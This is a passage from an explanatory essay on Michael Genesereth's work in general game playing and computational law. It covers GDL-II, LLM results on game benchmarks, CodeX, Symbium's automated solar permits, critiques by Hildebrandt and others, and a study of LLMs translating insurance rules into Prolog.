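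Monte Carlo search makes the first of these claims harder to defend because, as Thielscher pointed out in *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* (2011), it plays well without generating any knowledge of the particular game. CadiaPlayer could win without identifying what made a move good, and people had devised the clever part, its formula for choosing playouts. Genesereth's contrast with Deep Blue still holds, because the programmers had not analysed the game itself. But winning the competition is weak evidence that a program understands a game in any deeper sense. Metagaming is better evidence, because the program discovers something about the game's structure that is not stated in the rules.

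*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that GGP is no longer a useful benchmark for artificial general intelligence and proposes games whose rules change rapidly instead.

Genesereth and Björnsson admitted in 2013 that the technology had not found widespread use outside general game playing. They said this was partly because the name made the work sound frivolous. The organisers had repeatedly considered renaming the contest "General Problem Solving".

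GGP has been more successful in the classroom. Genesereth presented *General Game Playing - Killer App for Logic Programming* at a 2024 workshop on teaching Prolog. Games give students small, precise subjects to describe, and students soon face choices such as whether to record that a square is blank or leave out any mark. He reports that the GGP course is one of the most popular at Stanford and that students remember it years later. However, he acknowledges that competitive game-playing programs are usually written in languages such as C or Java, because managing time in a logic programming language is awkward. Many of them use logic programming only for the part that interprets the rules.

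### Chance, hidden information and unknown rules

The original GDL could not describe dice or hidden cards. In the games it described, every player knew the full position, and each combination of moves had exactly one result. This excluded poker, Battleship and most situations in business or politics.

Thielscher's extension, GDL-II, removes both limits. It adds a player called `random`, which makes chance moves such as dealing cards, and the word `sees`, which specifies what each player learns after a turn. In a card game, everyone may see that Ann has received a card while only Ann sees which one. Such games are much easier to describe than to play, because a player has to consider every position that fits what it has seen. In 2013, only rudimentary programs existed for these games.

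Genesereth and Björnsson also suggested withholding the rules. In "inductive" general game playing, programs would see examples of a game and work out its rules. In "really general" game playing, they would have only sensors, ways to act and a meter showing how well they were doing. The two researchers did not expect anyone to work on this soon.

### Learning systems and the position in 2026

While GGP researchers were improving their search methods, other groups built programs that learned games by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi this way, and its successor MuZero did not need the rules built in. But both had to train at length on each game. Thielscher had already explained that this suits GGP badly because a start clock of about 10 minutes leaves little time to learn, and games rarely come up twice.

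In 2026, Genesereth wrote that no machine learning program had ever won an official GGP competition, and that large language models (LLMs) would probably do no better because of limits on time and space and the use of nonsense words. He added that undergraduates with a little training in logic can write excellent players that run on a laptop.

The historical claim is weaker than it seems, because the last competition took place in 2016, before AlphaZero existed. Cluneplayer's practice games were also a simple kind of learning, and Genesereth and Björnsson themselves described them that way.

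Vinay Chaudhri, who wrote a logic programming textbook with Genesereth, has proposed a new contest that would give LLMs a fairer chance. He explained in Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* that programs in his "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, would receive the rules in plain English when the game begins. A program that broke a rule even once would fail.

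No official GGP competition has tested Genesereth's prediction about LLMs, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) provides some evidence. The games in this benchmark come without instructions, and leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, and that its notes expressed the workings of the games as logical rules. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Nonsense words are therefore unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the best LLMs, though a limit of one minute per move might be.

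## CodeX and computational law

In 2005, the year of the first general game playing competition, Genesereth and Nathaniel Love published the paper "Computational Law". Computational law is the branch of legal informatics that tries to automate legal analysis. Love and Genesereth (2005) argued that online commerce was well suited to this automation because the facts of a transaction were already in a form that computers could use.

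### How CodeX began

CodeX started the same year as a joint venture between Stanford's law school and its computer science department. Roland Vogl, who has a Stanford law degree, became executive director and Genesereth research director, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX at 20*.

Accounts differ on who founded CodeX. Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX's 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership* credits a team that included Vogl and Genesereth. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Law School yields new start-up* (2010) calls Joshua Walker the founder. Walker ran a Stanford project that collected data on intellectual property lawsuits, and he became chief executive when it turned into a company, Lex Machina. Both accounts can be right if Walker was one of several founders.

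In an interview on Stanford Law School's website, Vogl said that CodeX works on finding and managing legal documents, on systems that connect the people involved in legal matters, and on computational law, its main research interest. CodeX also holds an annual conference, FutureLaw. More than 600 people entered the hackathon held the week of the April 2026 conference, up from about 400 the year before, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026). They competed to build legal tools with LLMs, so CodeX's interests now extend well beyond its research director's logical method. The conference also covered courtroom uses of AI and whether traditional law firms can compete with new firms built around AI.

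### Advice at the moment of decision

Genesereth made his case for a general audience in a 2015 essay, "Computational Law: The Cop in the Backseat", which grew out of a talk to journalists. He asks the reader to imagine a business trip to another American state, where the traveller wonders what the speed limit is on a road, whether a U-turn is legal there, and whether they can send wine to an aunt in Virginia. Each question has a legal answer, but the traveller can't get it in time without a lot of work or an expert's help.

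Part of the difficulty is that exceptions may be far from the rules they modify. In his keynote talk *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth (2021) gave the example of flood damage to his own house. Page 32 of his insurance contract covered water damage, but page 112 withdrew the cover under various conditions "due to flood water". He argued that the law is supposed to help people predict the consequences of their actions, and that it fails if they cannot understand it.

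His remedy is software that gives advice when someone is about to act, like a friendly police officer in the back seat who tells the driver the speed limit. A phone might identify a flower as an orchid and warn its owner not to pick it. TurboTax, which works out Americans' taxes from the figures they enter, is a simple existing example. A legal search engine does not qualify, because a person still has to read what it finds. Computational law should provide "answers, not just documents", as Genesereth put it in CodeX's *What is Computational Law?* (2021). He did not expect it to replace lawyers in the foreseeable future, but thought it could save them routine work.

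### The office example

The 2015 essay shows how this works with a small company:

- John manages Ken and Kat.
- Jill manages Mary and Mike.
- John and Ken are in office 22.
- Jill and Kat are in office 24.

There are two rules. One defines an officemate, and the other bans managers from sharing an office with the people they manage:

- If X is in office Z, Y is in office Z, and X and Y are different people, then X is an officemate of Y.
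- If X and Y are officemates, and X manages Y, the arrangement is illegal.

A program can find the violation by deduction:

1. John and Ken are different people and both are in office 22, so John is an officemate of Ken.
2. John manages Ken, so both conditions of the ban are true and the arrangement is illegal.
3. Jill and Kat are also officemates, but Jill does not manage Kat, so they may stay where they are.

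The program can also work backwards from the ban to find a legal arrangement. Moving Ken to office 24 is enough, because he then shares with Jill and Kat, neither of whom manages him. (The solution printed in the essay repeats the original offices by mistake, so it still breaks the rule.)

The same technique can reveal rules that nobody could obey. Suppose managers may not share a room with subordinates, every project must have both, and everyone on one project, Skunkworks, must work in a single room. No choice of room would satisfy all three rules. A program can report this conflict before the company assigns any rooms.

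Genesereth also values this approach because a program can explain its answer by showing the steps that led to it. In his 2021 talk he described Portico, a prototype that checks building designs. When it rejected a plan, it compared the building's shadow line with the permitted one, and it could explain both on request.

Real laws are harder to translate. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. They could easily express the rule that a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there. Clauses that depend on what a minister believes, or that apply "unless the contrary is shown", were more difficult. Genesereth says later extensions to the logic have largely solved these problems.

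### Objections and replies

Other difficulties come from the law itself. Legal terms have open texture, meaning that it can be unclear whether they apply to a particular case. If a town bans vehicles from a park, for example, it is unclear whether the ban covers a skateboard, a pushchair or a helicopter hovering at 10 feet. Lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance because people keep inventing things, and politicians sometimes choose vague words to reach a compromise.

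Genesereth's solution is to avoid areas of law where such terms are common, or to let users make the judgement themselves when they enter the facts. Avoiding those areas works but leaves out much of the law. Letting users judge is less helpful to the people he most wants to reach. For example, a skateboarder who wants to know whether a skateboard is a vehicle would have to answer that question themselves.

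Lawyers also reason by analogy, often arguing from the resemblance between a new case and an old one. Edwina Rissland, a researcher in AI and law, and her co-authors wrote that law is not simply a matter of "applying rules to facts via modus ponens". Genesereth concedes that computational law "simply cannot be applied" to cases that need such reasoning. But he points out that judges sometimes decide so many similar cases that their rulings amount to exact rules, which a programmer can add to the statute. This is reasonable, but it does not help someone whose case is the first to raise a question.

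Genesereth also concedes that computational law treats the written law as definitive, whereas many judges weigh the interests of the people in front of them. It therefore suits civil law countries, where courts keep closer to the written code, better than common law countries such as the United States. But even in common law countries, many statutes, including building codes, export restrictions and workplace safety rules, leave judges little discretion.

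In 2021 Genesereth compared the law to Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly wrong but works for almost everything people do. Courts can deal with the exceptions, such as a man who speeds to hospital with his pregnant wife, and Genesereth called this work "debugging". The comparison is a little too favorable to legal software, because someone using a legal app may not know that their case is exceptional, whereas physicists know when Newton's laws stop working.

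Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, is more concerned with who gets to interpret the law. Normally a legislature passes a law, officials apply it, and an independent court has the last word on what it means. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) argues that putting a law into code merges these steps, because a programmer has to fix the meaning of each term in advance. For example, a benefits system might stop payments to anyone whose estimated risk of fraud passes a threshold that somebody chose before hearing from any claimants. Code also "freezes the future", in Hildebrandt's phrase, because it cannot adapt to events that nobody foresaw. On this view, open texture is a strength, since it gives people room to contest what a law means.

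In *Scoping AI & Law Projects* (2023), the French computer scientist Denis Merigoux builds on Hildebrandt's argument and accuses Genesereth of "textbook techno-solutionism" for turning to information technology without considering how lawyers and the people subject to the law cope with its complexity. Merigoux also objects that Genesereth admits the problem of open texture but still imagines legal apps everywhere.

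Jerrold Soh of Singapore Management University thinks such critics exaggerate the field's ambitions. Soh notes in *Computational Law in the Digital Age* that Love and Genesereth recommended these systems only where people can manage open texture, and compares the systems to maps, which are useful without showing everything. Laurence Diver, who worked on Hildebrandt's research project, is also less pessimistic. Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that some ways of coding rules could strengthen legal protection, depending on who uses them and at what stage.

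Hildebrandt's objection has little force against software that only gives advice, because a driver can ignore the friendly officer and argue in court. It is much stronger against software that decides or punishes, and Genesereth has discussed both kinds. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, he told journalists in 2015 that the officer in the back seat could be a "good cop" or a "bad cop". In 2021 he described a car that reports speeding to the authorities and shows the driver the mounting fines. He raised concerns about privacy and fairness, but left open whether this would be a good idea. He also expected at least partly automated court decisions "in the not too distant future". Soh's defence suits the 2005 paper better than these later proposals.

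### Symbium and SIPX

Building permits are a good practical test of computational law because many of the rules are exact and the applicant usually knows the facts. Genesereth founded Symbium in January 2018 with Leila Banijamali, a CodeX fellow, and Abhijeet Mohapatra, a Stanford doctoral student. Banijamali became chief executive and Genesereth chief scientific adviser, according to Builder's *Hive 50 Honors*. Their first customer was San Francisco's planning department, and they raised $4 million from investors a year later. The company now focuses on home energy projects such as solar panels. Symbium's *Our Story* compares its technology to TurboTax.

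City of Lancaster's *Instant Permits* explains how a resident of this Californian city applies for a solar permit:

1. The applicant enters an address, and Symbium finds data about the property and its past permits.
2. The applicant selects rooftop solar or battery storage and answers questions about the proposed system.
3. Symbium checks the answers against state and local rules and explains why the project passes or fails.
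4. The applicant submits the application and pays online, and Symbium verifies the contractor's and business licences.
5. If everything is in order, the permit arrives automatically, without a manual review or a visit to the city's offices.

City records suggest that this is often quick. The City of Burbank's *Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) lists a 10-panel Symbium project whose applicant applied on 17 August, appears to have received the permit the same day, and had final approval eight days later. But the city's January list includes a 12-panel Symbium project that seems to have waited about three months for its permit.

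The meaning of "instant" also varies by city. The City of Piedmont's *Solar building permit* page tells applicants to allow three days for processing. The City of Santa Clarita, according to *Instant Online Permits*, requires applicants to get approved documents from Symbium and then a permit from the city.

Adoption has grown quickly. When Vacaville launched the service in August 2023, nine other California jurisdictions had joined the same pilot, according to Planetizen's *City of Vacaville Launches Instant Solar Permitting* (2023). Symbium now lists 267 jurisdictions, 62 in California and 205 in Colorado, most of which use it only for solar panels and batteries.

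Californian law has helped. Senate Bill 379 required most of the state's cities and counties to adopt an automated solar permit system by September 2023 or September 2024, depending on their population (Hernandez, *Residential Solar Permit Reporting*, 2024). The California Energy Commission's *Residential Solar Permit Reporting User Guide* (2023) lists Symbium and a rival, SolarAPP+, as examples of suitable software. Californian cities have therefore shown that they can work with automated legal checks, but many were required to adopt a system of this kind.

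Bakersfield is stronger evidence of demand because it also uses Symbium for jobs such as replacing water heaters and fireplace inserts. Symbium's *The Modern Permitting Platform* reports more than 10,000 permits there and 75% faster processing, though these are the company's own figures.

Symbium also claims that its checks are 100% accurate, for instance in *Instant Solar Permitting in Colorado*. The same claim appears in the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *National Competition Highlights Innovative Technologies Addressing Challenges Facing Cities* (2025), which announced that Symbium had won a $10,000 prize. But even flawless deduction can still give wrong results if a programmer misreads the building code or an applicant enters the wrong measurement. A better test would be to have experienced city staff review a sample of the same applications by hand.

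CodeX research also led to SIPX, originally the Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange. IIPLA's *Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange* (2026) describes it as a CodeX project to reduce the cost of getting copyright permissions. CNI's *Franny Lee*, a profile of one of its founders, traces it to Stanford's computer science and law faculties. Universities used SIPX to supply course readings without paying again for material their libraries already had. SIPX became an independent business in 2012, according to ProQuest (2015), the information company that bought it.

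### Large language models and legal rules

Someone still has to translate each law into logic, and few people are expert in both law and programming. In his 2021 talk, Genesereth rejected the idea of having a computer read the law directly because he thought language software was too unreliable. He mentioned that Google had translated a line of *The Barber of Seville* for a colleague as "Dunkin Donuts indeed". He also argued that ordinary language is inherently ambiguous. For example, in "there is a girl in the room with a telescope", either the girl or the room may have the telescope.

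He made these points before ChatGPT, and his point about reliability is much less convincing now. His point about ambiguity is still correct, but it also applies to human translators, because a programmer who puts an ambiguous clause into logic has to decide what it means.

In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), Kant, Nabi and colleagues tried using LLMs to do the translation. Several of the researchers worked at CodeX, though Genesereth was not an author. They began with nine claims and a simplified insurance policy that pays people who go to hospital. In one test, seven LLMs read the policy and said whether it covered each claim. In another, the models translated both the policy and the claims into Prolog, and the researchers worked out what the translations implied. In a third, four models translated the policy using an expert's guidance on what facts a claim would contain.

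These are the average scores of the three models that took part in all the tests:

| Model | Direct answers | Prolog without guidance | Prolog with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| OpenAI o1 (a preview version in the first two tests) | 88% | 89% | 100% |

Without guidance, most models did worse in Prolog than when they answered directly. The policy excludes injuries from certain activities, such as police service, and excludes anyone aged 80 or over. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined these exclusions with "and" instead of "or", which would allow a claim from an 85-year-old who had fallen ill. When answering directly, six of the seven models failed every time to recognize that the policy covered an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle.

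The researchers then tried the guided method on two fertility benefits in Stanford's student health plan, which have longer and more complicated rules. OpenAI o1 scored 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o scored 56% and 37%. In one translation, GPT-4o left out a requirement that women aged 39 or over must have had a hormone test in the previous six months.

The perfect scores on the simple policy are less impressive than they look. In the guided test the claims were already in Prolog, so people had done some of the interpretation that the models had to do themselves in the other tests. Nine claims is also a very small sample. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores are weak evidence of what LLMs can do now. Still, a finished logic program gives the same answer every time, and a lawyer who knows Prolog can check it line by line.

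Soh suggests two other ways to combine LLMs with rules. A program could check the cases an LLM cites against a list of real ones to catch invented citations. An LLM could also give a provisional opinion on a vague term such as "reasonable efforts" while lawyers consider the question properly. This would make open texture easier to work with, but a person would still have to decide.

FutureLaw took up the subject in April 2026. Stanford Law School's *Computational Law as a Blueprint for AI Reasoning* describes a session on whether people can inspect the knowledge in "reasoning models" and get formal guarantees about their conclusions. The five listed speakers included Mohapatra, Marzieh Nabi from the insurance study, and Vinay Chaudhri, but not Genesereth. The organisers doubted that high test scores necessarily show genuine reasoning. Their case for guarantees is stronger, because someone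 who loses a benefit needs reasons they can challenge, even if the system is very capable.

Soh models such guarantees on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that translated mathematical problems into a formal language in which a computer could check the proofs. Law is harder because even when a computer can check that a conclusion follows from the coded rules, people may still disagree about whether the code means the same as the statute.
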